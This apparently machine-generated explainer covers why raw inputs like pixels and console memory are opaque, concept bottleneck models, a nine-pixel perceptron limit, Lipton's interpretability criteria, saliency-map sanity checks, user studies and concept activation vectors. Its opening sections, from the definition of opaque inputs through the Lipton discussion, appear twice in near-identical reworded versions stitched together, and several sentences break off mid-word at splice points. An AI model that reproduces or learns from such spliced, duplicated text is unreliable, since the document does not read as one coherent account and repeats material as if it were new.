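# Opaque raw inputs and human-readable concepts in interpretable machine learning

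## What makes an input opaque

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure sets using examples. Research on interpretable machine learning aims to help people follow how the function gets from its input to its output. Most of that work concerns the function itself, often called a black box, but some of the difficulty comes from the numbers the function receives. A model receives a knee X-ray as a grid of brightness values, and it sometimes receives a video game as the contents of the console's memory. Neither a doctor nor a player can do much with such a list of numbers.

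One remedy is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a short list of named properties, such as whether an X-ray shows a bone spur, and then makes its decision from those predictions alone. The idea goes back at least to 2009, when researchers used it to recognise faces and animals. End-to-end neural networks, which go from input to answer without first predicting named properties, soon became more accurate than those early versions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks under its current name. The survey *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) covers two papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

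In *LICORICE*, a paper on training game-playing agents of this kind with few human labels, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) argue for the design on the grounds that the bottleneck makes final decisions depend on concepts "instead of on opaque raw inputs". The word *opaque* seems wrong for images at first, because anyone looking at a photograph of a crow sees the crow at once, and the model takes in the same photograph.

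### The picture and the list

An image model computes on a list of numbers rather than the picture a person sees. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky et al., 2012) describes a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each photograph reached the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in all. The team subtracted the training-set average from each pixel, so a red value of −12 means roughly "12 units less red here than usual".

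If the pixel values of a photograph of a crow were printed in a column, a person reading them could not recognize the crow. A person looking at the photograph never reads those values, because their visual system recognizes the crow automatically, by steps they could not report. The introductory chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, an online textbook, makes the same point, that getting from pixels to categories may take millions of computations that lie beyond conscious understanding "even if our eyes manage the task effortlessly". So seeing the crow does not help explain why the model answered "crow". A step-by-step account of the model's calculation would begin with individual pixel values, such as the one at position 71,204, and the weights by which the first layer multiplies them, then continue through the remaining steps.

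The numbers also change in ways that have nothing to do with the bird. To get more training data, Krizhevsky and colleagues cut random 224 by 224 patches from 256 by 256 images and mirrored them, which enlarged the training set by a factor of 2,048 and left every label correct. Moving the patch by a single column can alter almost every number in the list, but the image still shows a crow. They also looked for photographs that produced similar numbers deep inside the network. This matched dogs with dogs and elephants with elephants, in a variety of poses, even though the photographs were generally not close to one another pixel by pixel.

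The *raw input* is the set of numbers a model receives before any learned processing. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* lists pixels from cameras, sound waves from microphones and character sequences from web requests as examples. A *feature* is a quantity that a model uses to make its decision, usually one that a programmer's rule or a trained network computes from the raw input. People who work with tables of data also call the columns features. An *activation* is a number that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input, and it usually has no name. A *state vector* is a list of numbers describing the situation of an agent (a program that chooses actions), in which each position always stands for the same quantity. A *concept* is a property with a name that the intended reader already uses, such as "bone spur" or "wing colour".

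In symbols, a concept bottleneck model is ŷ = f(g(x)), where the concept predictor g turns the raw input x into concept values and the label predictor f turns those values into the output ŷ. For an agent the output is an action, and the formula otherwise stays as it is. (Readers who go on to Knab and colleagues should know that they split g in two: an encoder that produces a list of unnamed activations, and a second function that turns those into concept values. Only the encoder keeps the letter g.)

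The formula shows that the decision still depends on the opaque inputs, the pixels, but only through the concept values that g computes from them, as Ye and colleagues also state when they give the definition. The design does not make g any easier to read. Knab and colleagues call the result selective interpretability, meaning that a reader can follow the model from the concept values onwards, while everything before them may be as complicated as in any other network.

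### Nine pixels

It would be natural to put the trouble with pixels down to their number. Quantity is part of it, but a picture with nine pixels already has the deeper problem. Number the pixels of a 3 by 3 grid row by row:

```
1 2 3
4 5 6
7 8 9
```

Each pixel is either dark (1) or white (0). In three pictures, the dark pixels form a vertical bar (1-4-7, 2-5-8 or 3-6-9). In three others, they form a horizontal bar (1-2-3, 4-5-6 or 7-8-9). The task, which a child can do, is to tell the vertical bars from the horizontal ones.

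Now try to do it by weighing pixels one at a time. Give every pixel a weight, w₁ to w₉, add up the weights of the dark pixels, and answer "vertical" if the score exceeds some threshold θ. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied machines that decide in this way, by adding up evidence from many small tests and comparing the total with a threshold. Here each test looks at one pixel. The six scores are:

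- vertical: w₁ + w₄ + w₇, w₂ + w₅ + w₈, w₃ + w₆ + w₉
- horizontal: w₁ + w₂ + w₃, w₄ + w₅ + w₆, w₇ + w₈ + w₉

The three vertical bars together cover each pixel exactly once, and so do the three horizontal bars. The scores in each group therefore add up to W = w₁ + w₂ + … + w₉, and both groups have the same average, W/3. If the rule worked, every vertical score would be above θ and every horizontal score would be at or below θ, so the vertical average would be higher than the horizontal one. Since the averages are equal, no set of weights can make the rule work, regardless of the amount of training or the number of examples.

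Suppose a rule gives each pixel in the left and middle columns a weight of 1 and each pixel in the right column a weight of −2, and classifies a picture as vertical if its score is above 0. The vertical bars score 3, 3 and −6, and each horizontal bar scores 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The rule classifies five of the six pictures correctly but misses the vertical bar on the right. Other weights can classify that bar correctly, but they misclassify at least one other picture.

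A dark pixel in the top left corner occurs in one vertical bar and one horizontal bar, so on its own it is not evidence for either orientation, and the same is true of the other eight pixels. The orientation depends on which pixels are dark together. The bars are a small case of a general result that Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky prove in their lecture slides, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*. They take two patterns with the same number of dark pixels and let each move to any position on the grid, wrapping around at the edges. Their patterns have four dark pixels, so every pixel is dark in exactly four of the positions, and the scores over all positions add up to four times the sum of the weights for both patterns. They trace the wider theorem to Minsky and Papert.

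The solution is to compute intermediate numbers between the pixels and the decision. One number is 1 when the whole left column is dark and 0 otherwise, and two more do the same for the middle and right columns. The answer is "vertical" if any of the three is 1. This solves the task, and each number has a simple name, such as "the left column is full". This is a small concept bottleneck, except that a person wrote the rules by hand. Koh and colleagues draw the same distinction between their models and traditional feature engineering, since they train g, the function that computes the concepts, on examples in which people have labeled them.

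In an ordinary deep network, hidden units compute activations, the numbers between the input and the output. Training determines how they do this without people specifying what the activations should represent. Hinton and colleagues remark that this is difficult because "nobody is telling us directly what the hidden units should do". Activations have no names for the same reason. In a concept bottleneck, by contrast, people specify what one layer of units should compute.

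The limit applies to explanations that give each pixel a fixed weight for or against an answer, regardless of the other pixels. No such explanation can state the rule that separates the bars, although a network with one hidden layer can separate them. The failed scorer was about as transparent as a model gets, with nine weights and one threshold, all visible. A model's complexity doesn't determine whether its inputs mean anything to a reader.

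Single numbers are sometimes enough, though. Minsky and Papert give the example of a seesaw with seven evenly spaced places for pebbles. If the places are numbered from 1 to 7 and a pebble at place i gets the weight i − 4, the seesaw tips to the right exactly when the total is above zero. Each entry bears on the answer by itself, and its weight is its distance from the pivot, counted as negative on the left, so the raw list is readable for that question. Similarly, equal weights on single pixels are enough to determine whether more than half of a nine-pixel picture is dark, with no concepts needed.

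### Inputs that a person can read one at a time

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for calling models interpretable without an agreed meaning of the word, and asked that anyone making the claim first define the term. One definition he examines is *decomposability*, which requires every input, parameter and calculation in a model to have its own intuitive explanation. A branching point in a decision tree, for instance, might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". He notes that the inputs must therefore be individually interpretable, so even a simple model does not qualify if its features are anonymous or heavily engineered.

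Pixels do not meet that standard. The entry for row 60, column 110 may hold part of a beak in one photograph and a patch of sky in the next. A weight on that entry would apply to whatever appears there, and people have no views about how much that should matter.

Lipton had reservations about decomposability, and they apply equally to concepts. Even when an input is perfectly readable, its weight can mislead because it depends on the model's other inputs. His example is the association between vaccination and flu risk, which may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people have been vaccinated. Among the old, flu strikes 10 per cent of the vaccinated and 20 per cent of the unvaccinated. Among the young, the rates are 1 and 2 per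 cent. The vaccine halves the risk in both groups, but because most of the vaccinated are old, the combined groups have 82 cases among the 1,000 vaccinated and 56 among the 1,000 unvaccinated. A model whose only input is vaccination will therefore give it a weight that suggests harm, and adding age as an input reverses the sign.

A stricter standard in the same paper is *simulatability*, which requires that a person could take the input and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. The size of the input therefore matters. Even a model that only multiplies each number in a colour photograph by a weight and adds the results would take a person about 42 hours at one multiplication per second. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a person cannot follow any of them once there are enough inputs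 or branches.

In one passage, he seems to suggest the opposite. He observes that deep networks tend to run on raw or lightly processed features, which are at least "intuitively meaningful", whereas linear models often need elaborate hand-made features to perform as well. On this view, pixels are more readable than those hand-made features. I think the two positions are compatible because they concern different things.

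## What makes an input opaque

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets using examples. Interpretable machine learning tries to let people follow how this function turns inputs into outputs. Most of this work concerns the function itself, often called a black box, but the inputs can also be hard to understand. A model receives a knee X-ray as a grid of brightness values, and sometimes receives a video game as the contents of the console's memory. Neither a doctor nor a player can learn much from reading these numbers.

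One remedy is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a short list of named properties, such as whether the X-ray shows a bone spur, and then makes its decision from those predictions alone. The idea goes back at least to 2009, when researchers used it to recognise faces and animals. End-to-end neural networks, which go from input to answer with no named step in between, soon became more accurate than those early versions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks, under its current name. Of the works surveyed in *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), two were from 2020 and 50 were from 2025.

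Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) justify the design in *LICORICE*, a paper on training game-playing agents of this kind with few human labels. They write that the bottleneck makes final decisions depend on concepts "instead of on opaque raw inputs". For images, the word *opaque* seems wrong at first, because anyone can see the crow in a photograph of one, and the model receives that same photograph.

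### The picture and the list

An image model calculates on a list of numbers rather than on the picture a person sees. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky et al., 2012) described a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and whose success led computer-vision researchers to switch to deep networks. Each photograph reached the network as a square of 224 by 224 points with three numbers per point, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in total. The team also subtracted the training-set average from each pixel, so a red value of −12 means roughly "12 units less red here than usual".

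A person who sees those numbers printed in a column cannot see the crow in them. A person looking at the photograph never reads the numbers, because their visual system recognizes the crow automatically, by steps they could not report. The introductory chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, an online textbook, similarly notes that getting from pixels to categories may take millions of computations that lie beyond conscious understanding "even if our eyes manage the task effortlessly". Seeing the crow therefore does not help explain why the model answered "crow". An account of the model's actual calculation would begin with the value at position 71,204 and the weight by which the first layer multiplies it, and continue through the rest of the values and weights.

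The numbers also change for reasons unrelated to the bird. To get more training data, Krizhevsky and colleagues cut 224 by 224 patches at random places out of 256 by 256 images and mirrored them, which enlarged the training set by a factor of 2,048 and left every label correct. Moving the patch by a single column can alter almost every entry in the list, but the picture still shows a crow. When the researchers looked for photographs that produced similar numbers deep inside the network, they got dogs with dogs and elephants with elephants, in a variety of poses, even though those photographs were generally not close to one another pixel by pixel.

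The *raw input* is the set of numbers a model receives before any learned processing. Examples in the textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* include pixels from cameras, sound waves from microphones and character sequences from web requests. A *feature* is a quantity that a model weighs in reaching its decision, usually one that a programmer's rule or a trained network computes from the raw input. People who work with tables of data also call the columns features. An *activation* is a number that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input, and it usually has no name. A *state vector* is a list of numbers describing the situation of an agent (a program that chooses actions), and each position in the list always stands for the same quantity. A *concept* is a property with a name that the intended reader already uses, such as "bone spur" or "wing colour".

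In symbols, a concept bottleneck model is ŷ = f(g(x)), where the concept predictor g turns the raw input x into concept values and the label predictor f turns those values into the output ŷ. For an agent the output is an action, and the formula otherwise stays as it is. (Readers who go on to Knab and colleagues should know that they split g in two: an encoder that produces a list of unnamed activations, and a second function that turns those into concept values. Only the encoder keeps the letter g.)

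In this formula, the decision still depends on the opaque inputs, the pixels, because g computes every concept value from them. But it depends on them only through the concepts, as Ye and colleagues state when they give the definition. The design also does not make g easier to read. A reader can follow the model from the concept values onwards, but everything before them may be as complicated as in any other network. Knab and colleagues call this selective interpretability.

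### Nine pixels

It would be natural to put the trouble with pixels down to their number. Quantity is part of it, but a picture with nine pixels already has the deeper problem. Number the pixels of a 3 by 3 grid row by row:

```
1 2 3
4 5 6
7 8 9
```

Each pixel is either dark (1) or white (0). Three pictures show a vertical bar, with dark pixels {1, 4, 7}, {2, 5, 8} or {3, 6, 9}. Three others show a horizontal bar, with dark pixels {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. The task, which a child can do, is to tell the vertical bars from the horizontal ones.

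Now try to do it by weighing pixels one at a time. Give every pixel a weight, w₁ to w₉, add up the weights of the dark pixels, and answer "vertical" if the score exceeds some threshold θ. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied machines that decide in this way, by adding up evidence from many small tests and comparing the total with a threshold. Here each test looks at one pixel. The six scores are:

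- vertical: w₁ + w₄ + w₇, w₂ + w₅ + w₈, w₃ + w₆ + w₉
- horizontal: w₁ + w₂ + w₃, w₄ + w₅ + w₆, w₇ + w₈ + w₉

The three vertical bars together cover each pixel exactly once, and so do the three horizontal bars. The scores in each group therefore add up to W = w₁ + w₂ + … + w₉, and their average is W/3. If the rule worked, every vertical score would be above θ, so W/3 would be above θ. Every horizontal score would be at or below θ, so W/3 would also be at or below θ. This is a contradiction, so no set of weights can make the rule work, regardless of the amount of training or the number of examples.

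One rule gives each pixel in the left and middle columns a weight of 1 and each pixel in the right column a weight of −2, with the threshold at 0. The vertical bars score 3, 3 and −6, and each horizontal bar scores 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The rule classifies five of the six pictures correctly but gets the vertical bar on the right wrong. Other weights can classify that bar correctly, but they then get another picture wrong.

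A dark pixel in the top left corner occurs in one vertical bar and one horizontal bar, so on its own it is evidence for neither orientation, and the same is true of the other eight pixels. The answer depends on which pixels are dark together. The bars are a small case of a general result that Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky prove in their lecture slides, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*. They take two patterns with equally many dark pixels and let each slide to any place on the grid, wrapping around at the edges. Their patterns have four dark pixels, so every pixel is dark in exactly four of the positions, and the scores over all positions add up to four times the sum of the weights for either pattern. They credit Minsky and Papert with the wider theorem, which covers any group of transformations, roughly a set whose members can be combined or undone without leaving the set.

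The solution is to compute something between the pixels and the decision. One new number is 1 when the whole left column is dark and 0 otherwise, and two others work the same way for the middle and right columns. The answer is "vertical" if any of the three is 1. This solves the task, and each new number has a plain name, such as "the left column is full". It is a small concept bottleneck, except that a person wrote the rules for the three numbers by hand. Koh and colleagues make the same distinction between their models and traditional feature engineering, since they train g, which maps inputs to concepts, on examples in which people have marked the concepts.

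In an ordinary deep network, training determines the activations, the numbers computed between input and output, without people specifying what each should represent. Hinton and colleagues remark that this is difficult because "nobody is telling us directly what the hidden units should do", where hidden units are the parts of the network that compute these numbers. For the same reason, the activations have no names. In a concept bottleneck, people specify what one layer of units should compute.

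Current models can separate the bars, since a network with one hidden layer is enough. But no explanation that gives each pixel a fixed weight, regardless of the other pixels, can express the rule that separates them. The scorer that failed was about as transparent as a model gets, with only nine weights and one threshold, all visible. The simplicity of a model therefore doesn't determine whether people can understand its inputs.

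Individual input values can sometimes be understood on their own, though. Minsky and Papert give the example of a seesaw with seven evenly spaced places for pebbles. If the places are numbered from 1 to 7 and a pebble at place i gets the weight i − 4, the seesaw tips to the right exactly when the weights add up to more than zero. Each pebble affects the answer separately, and its weight is its signed distance from the pivot. The nine pixels are also readable for some questions, such as whether more than half of the picture is dark, which can be answered by counting the dark pixels.

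### Inputs that a person can read one at a time

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant, and asked them to define it before making the claim. One definition he examines, *decomposability*, requires every input, parameter and calculation in a model to have its own intuitive explanation. In a decision tree, for instance, a branching point might correspond to the description "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". He notes that this definition requires each input to be interpretable on its own, which rules out some models with anonymous or highly engineered features, even if the models are otherwise simple.

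A pixel fails that standard. The entry for row 60, column 110 may hold part of a beak in one photograph and a patch of sky in the next. A weight on that entry would apply to whatever appears there, so people would have no basis for judging whether the weight is sensible.

Lipton had reservations about decomposability, and they apply to concepts too. The weight on a readable input can still mislead. His example is the association between vaccination and the risk of flu, which may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity. Suppose 800 of 1,000 old people are vaccinated, and 10 per cent of them get flu, compared with 20 per cent of the unvaccinated. Among 1,000 young people, 200 are vaccinated, and the rates are 1 and 2 per cent. Vaccinated people have half the risk in both groups. But when the groups are combined, there are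 82 cases among the 1,000 vaccinated and 56 among the 1,000 unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are old. A model whose only input is vaccination will give it a weight that makes it look harmful, and adding age reverses the sign. A reader who knew exactly what the input meant could still conclude very little from its weight without knowing the model's other inputs.

A stricter standard in the same paper is *simulatability*, which requires that a person could take the input and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Even a simple model that multiplies each number in a colour photograph by a weight and adds the results would take a person about 42 hours at one multiplication per second. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because with enough inputs or branches any of them becomes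 too large for a person to work through.

One passage of his seems to contradict this. He observes that deep networks tend to use raw or lightly processed features, which are at least "intuitively meaningful", whereas linear models often need elaborate hand-made features to perform as well. On this view, pixels are more readable than engineered features. The two positions are compatible. A person can display all the pixels together and reason about what the picture contains, which is no longer possible once an engineer has replaced the picture with forty derived statistics. But seeing the whole picture doesn't show a reader what one pixel contributed.

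A state vector can be opaque for a different reason: each entry has a fixed meaning, but the reader may not know what it is. (The term is narrower than "state", which researchers on learning agents use for whatever the agent receives, including screen images.) For example, a robot arm's state vector might list the angle of each joint. If the third entry is the elbow angle, it is the elbow angle at every moment and in every run, so a rule such as "slow down when the elbow bends past a right angle" keeps its meaning. Without the documentation, however, a reader who sees 1.57 in the third entry cannot tell that it refers to the elbow.

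Console memory is opaque because its bytes have no names, which documentation can fix. For a boxing game, Ye and colleagues used software that recovers the positions of important objects from the game's memory by reverse engineering, with a little noise. Once someone works out which byte holds a boxer's position, they can write it down, and the note will apply to every later frame, provided the game uses that byte for nothing else. Nobody could write such a note for the pixel at row 60, column 110, because what it shows changes from one image to the next. Interpreting pixels therefore requires a computation that finds a feature, such as a bird's beak, wherever it appears. In a concept bottleneck model, the function g performs this computation.

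### Five questions to put to a number

Opacity covers several separate problems, and an input can have one without having another. Five questions distinguish these problems. The questions draw on work by Lipton and by Koh and colleagues, but they are meant for comparing the cases below and are not an established test.

1. Does the number mean the same thing in every input? The meaning has to concern the case itself. A pixel always measures light at one spot on the sensor, and that is not enough.
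2. Does it have a name the reader uses? The elbow angle has one, and an undocumented memory byte does not.
3. Can the reader check its value? In an illustration by Knab and colleagues, a model looks set to misclassify a living room because it has given "bed" a strength of 0.8. A user can see that there is no bed and set the value to 0.
4. Are there few enough to follow? The bird models of Koh and colleagues use 112 attributes, which is far below 150,528 and still more than most people would read through for one photograph.
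5. Can the reader change one number alone and still have a possible case? Asking whether the model would still predict severe arthritis without the bone spur makes sense if there could be such a knee. If a model stores "black wings" and "brown wings" as separate entries, switching off the first alone may leave a bird whose wings have no colour.

The second question is the easiest to pass and to overrate. Knab and colleagues distinguish a concept's semantics (what it should stand for) from its grounding (how the model detects it in the data). A designer can write "bone spur" beside an entry that g computes from something else in the image, so a good answer to the second question is of little use without good answers to the first and third. The fifth also needs care. Koh and colleagues stress that editing a concept value shows how the model's answer depends on that value. It does not show what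 would happen to a patient whose knee really changed.

All five answers depend on the reader. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define an explainable system as one that gives details or reasons that make its functioning clear *to a given audience*, whose skills and goals both count. "Joint space narrowing" is a concept to a radiologist but jargon to many patients. The programmer who wrote a game may read its memory bytes as easily as words. The reader's purpose matters just as much, and for some purposes pixels are more useful than concepts. A technician looking for a dead spot on a camera sensor needs the value at row 60, column 110, and has no use for "wing colour".

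## The zebra photograph: what pixel-level explanations leave out

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "zebra", and someone asks whether the stripes mattered. The question is about a concept, but the model received pixel values, and the most common explanations of image models also refer to pixels. These explanations are *saliency maps*, which mark the pixels that most affected the output. The methods that produce them are called attribution methods.

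### What a gradient map measures

A classifier computes a score for each category, called a logit, and picks the category with the highest one. Let h(x) be the zebra score for photograph x. If one pixel value changes by a tiny amount while the others stay fixed, the resulting change in the zebra score divided by the change in the pixel value is the derivative ∂h/∂x for that pixel. All the derivatives together form the gradient, and displaying the size of each one as brightness gives a saliency map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented an early version and used the maps as a starting point for cutting objects out of their backgrounds, so the maps do carry information about where the object is.

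Saliency maps show much less about what the model responds to in a place than about which place matters. For example, a picture might have only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, where 1 is dark and 0 is white. Model A computes the score (x₁ − x₂)², which is high whenever the pixels differ, making it a crude stripe detector. Model B computes 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 1, which is high only when the left pixel is darker. For the picture (1, 0), both models give a score of 1 and have the gradient (2, −2), so their saliency maps are identical. For the picture (0, 1), model A still gives 1, but model B gives −3. The maps for (1, 0) therefore don't show which model detects contrast and which detects darkness on the left.

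The pixels on a zebra's flank contain stripes, black and white colouring, fur and part of a horse-like outline, so a map that highlights them is consistent with a model that uses any of these. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, describe this as knowing "where" without "what". A map can show that a model uses an animal's ears without showing whether it matters that they are pointed or round. The meaning of a map also depends on which classes are being compared. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of a map that highlights fur texture, which might help explain why a model chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but not why it chose "dog" over "cat".

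The plain gradient has another weakness. If a photograph has so many stripes that the zebra score has levelled off, changing any single pixel does almost nothing, even though the stripes together made the score high. Several other methods try to improve on it:

- Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value.
- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients on the way from a blank picture to the photograph, then multiplies by the difference between the two.
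- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies.
- Guided Backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards through the network.
- GradCAM uses the last layer that still has a rough grid of positions, which gives a coarser map.
- Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the score falls.

All of them still return a number for each place in the photograph.

### Maps from scrambled networks

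Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of a network trained on ImageNet photographs with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the input in 17 steps. Maps that reflect what the network learned should change as its weights are replaced. The plain gradient and GradCAM maps did change, but the Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. The maps from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together, also stayed the same.

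"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also describes a second test, in which networks were trained on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of those labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. When one of them was given a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer.

In the first test, maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, lost their relation to the original almost at once. Both methods multiply gradients by the picture or something close to it, and a photograph multiplied by random noise still looks like the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a standard image-processing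 tool with no trained model. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, so a map can look sensible to a person without describing the model.

The strongest reply came from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They accept that a good map should depend on the model's parameters, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One common measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, contains the factor

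(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that drew random dots would therefore do very well. Gradient maps are noisy, and this helps them pass.

Binder and colleagues also object that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so an accurate map should mark the lake as irrelevant both before and after randomisation. When the researchers instead blurred the regions that each map marked as relevant and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient × input and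 Integrated Gradients.

These findings are compatible. Guided Backpropagation may mark places that matter, since the edges of an object often do. It may still be useless for debugging a model, because a broken model would give the same map.

Researchers still use the randomisation test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues and treats the test as one diagnostic among others. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it to LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole patches of an image. After full randomisation of two networks, the structure of the maps still had a correlation of about 0.86 with the originals, although the pixel rankings had changed considerably. The patch outlines come from the photograph, so randomising the network does not change them. The status of Integrated Gradients remains unsettled. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026)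 lists it as passing both tests, whereas Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake its maps from a network trained on random labels for genuine ones.

### Deletion tests and repairs

Deletion tests remove the marked pixels and measure how far the score falls. The program has to replace each deleted pixel with something, such as black, an average colour or noise, and this choice can affect the results. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that their ranking changed with the filler.

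The result also depends on the model. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, studied detectors of AI-made product photographs and tested whether deleting what a map highlights lowers the detector's score more than deleting regions at random. For their final detector, 12 of 17 maps beat the random one on AI-edited photographs, and 8 did on fully generated photographs. For an earlier detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, none did. These results give pixel attribution some support, since many maps pick out regions that affect a responsive model. But Kuturin and colleagues say that beating a random map does not make a map a faithful explanation. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026), a study of rock images, found that deletion scores could not be used to rank the methods or to show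 that any of them was equivalent to random order.

Other recent work tries to make the maps less fragile. Changes to a photograph that are too small to see can change a map substantially while the model's answer stays the same. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, simplify and smooth the maps so that they can guarantee that each pixel's importance holds under any change below a certain size. They report that the certified maps are robust and faithful across 12 methods and 5 ImageNet models. But a certified map that highlights the zebra's flank still doesn't show whether the model used the stripes, the colour or the fur.

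*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) moves partway from pixels to concepts. Its method uses a second model to divide each photograph into segments, then combines the segments' saliency across a whole class, so nobody has to look through hundreds of maps. Six attribution methods largely agreed about the Chihuahua class. By contrast, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) shows that different methods highlight different pixels in the same image. Methods may agree about larger regions while disagreeing about pixels, in which case regions would be safer to report. But a segment still only gives a location, which can't separate a zebra's stripes from the rest of its coat.

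### Whether maps help people

A more practical test is whether people who have seen the maps can predict what the model will do. Colin and colleagues ran this test with 1,150 online participants. Participants saw five images and the model's answers, with or without saliency maps, and then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. Each participant did this three times.

In one task, the model separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the last round, people who had trained without maps predicted the model's answers correctly 62.9 per cent of the time, compared with 84.1 per cent for people who had seen GradCAM maps. In another task, which used two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad each improved accuracy by about 13 per cent relative to no maps. None of the six methods helped in a task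 with kit foxes and red foxes, where the model had misclassified half of the images.

Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on the foxes because they show only where to look. Looking at the snow is enough to work out the rule for huskies and wolves, but if a map marks the ears of both kinds of fox, the user still has to find out what about the ears matters. Consistent with this explanation, the maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more similar, though with only three pairs of classes the evidence is only suggestive. Scores on deletion tests did not predict which maps would help people, and the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative.

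In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies, with 50 participants each, on whether explanations help people notice a model's mistakes. When people saw a bird photograph with one prediction and its GradCAM map, they accepted 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions but also 67.2 per cent of the incorrect ones. In another task, they saw maps for four possible species, without the names, and had to choose the right species. They succeeded 71.2 per cent of the time when the model was right but only 26.4 per cent when it was wrong, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They were better at identifying the species the model had chosen, succeeding 53.6 per cent of the time even when the model was wrong. The maps therefore helped people somewhat in identifying the model's choice, but gave them almost no help in judging whether it was correct.

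*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the questions in HIVE, but its objections concern the models HIVE covered that compare images with stored examples, so they have less bearing on the GradCAM results. Those results are consistent with the wider evidence. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps helped in some cases, had no effect in more, and left people doing worse in quite a few. The maps also tended to make people agree with the AI when it was wrong.

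Trust ratings are weak evidence that a saliency map is useful. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a study in which 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. A person can give high ratings on both and still be unable to predict what the model will do next.

### A direction for stripes

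Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start from the concept instead. They describe the difficulty as a mismatch between two vector spaces (a vector space is, roughly, the set of all lists of numbers of some fixed length). The model's space, E_m, has axes for pixel values and activations. The human space, E_h, has axes for the concepts that people use, and nobody has a complete list of those. An interpretation is then a function from E_m to E_h, which they accept may fail in places and cannot cover every human concept. They call this function g, as in a concept bottleneck model, but here an analyst supplies it after training and it is not part of the model. In these terms, a saliency map stays in E_m, because its output is also a set of numbers about pixels.

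Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), looks for a direction among the activations that corresponds to a concept such as "striped":

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. They need not come from the model's training data.
2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum and a threshold, to separate the two sets of activations.
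4. Take the vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side. This is the concept activation vector, v.
5. For each zebra photograph, compute how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move in the direction of v. This is the directional derivative, S = ∇h · v, where h is now a function of the activations.
6. Count the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. This is the TCAV score.

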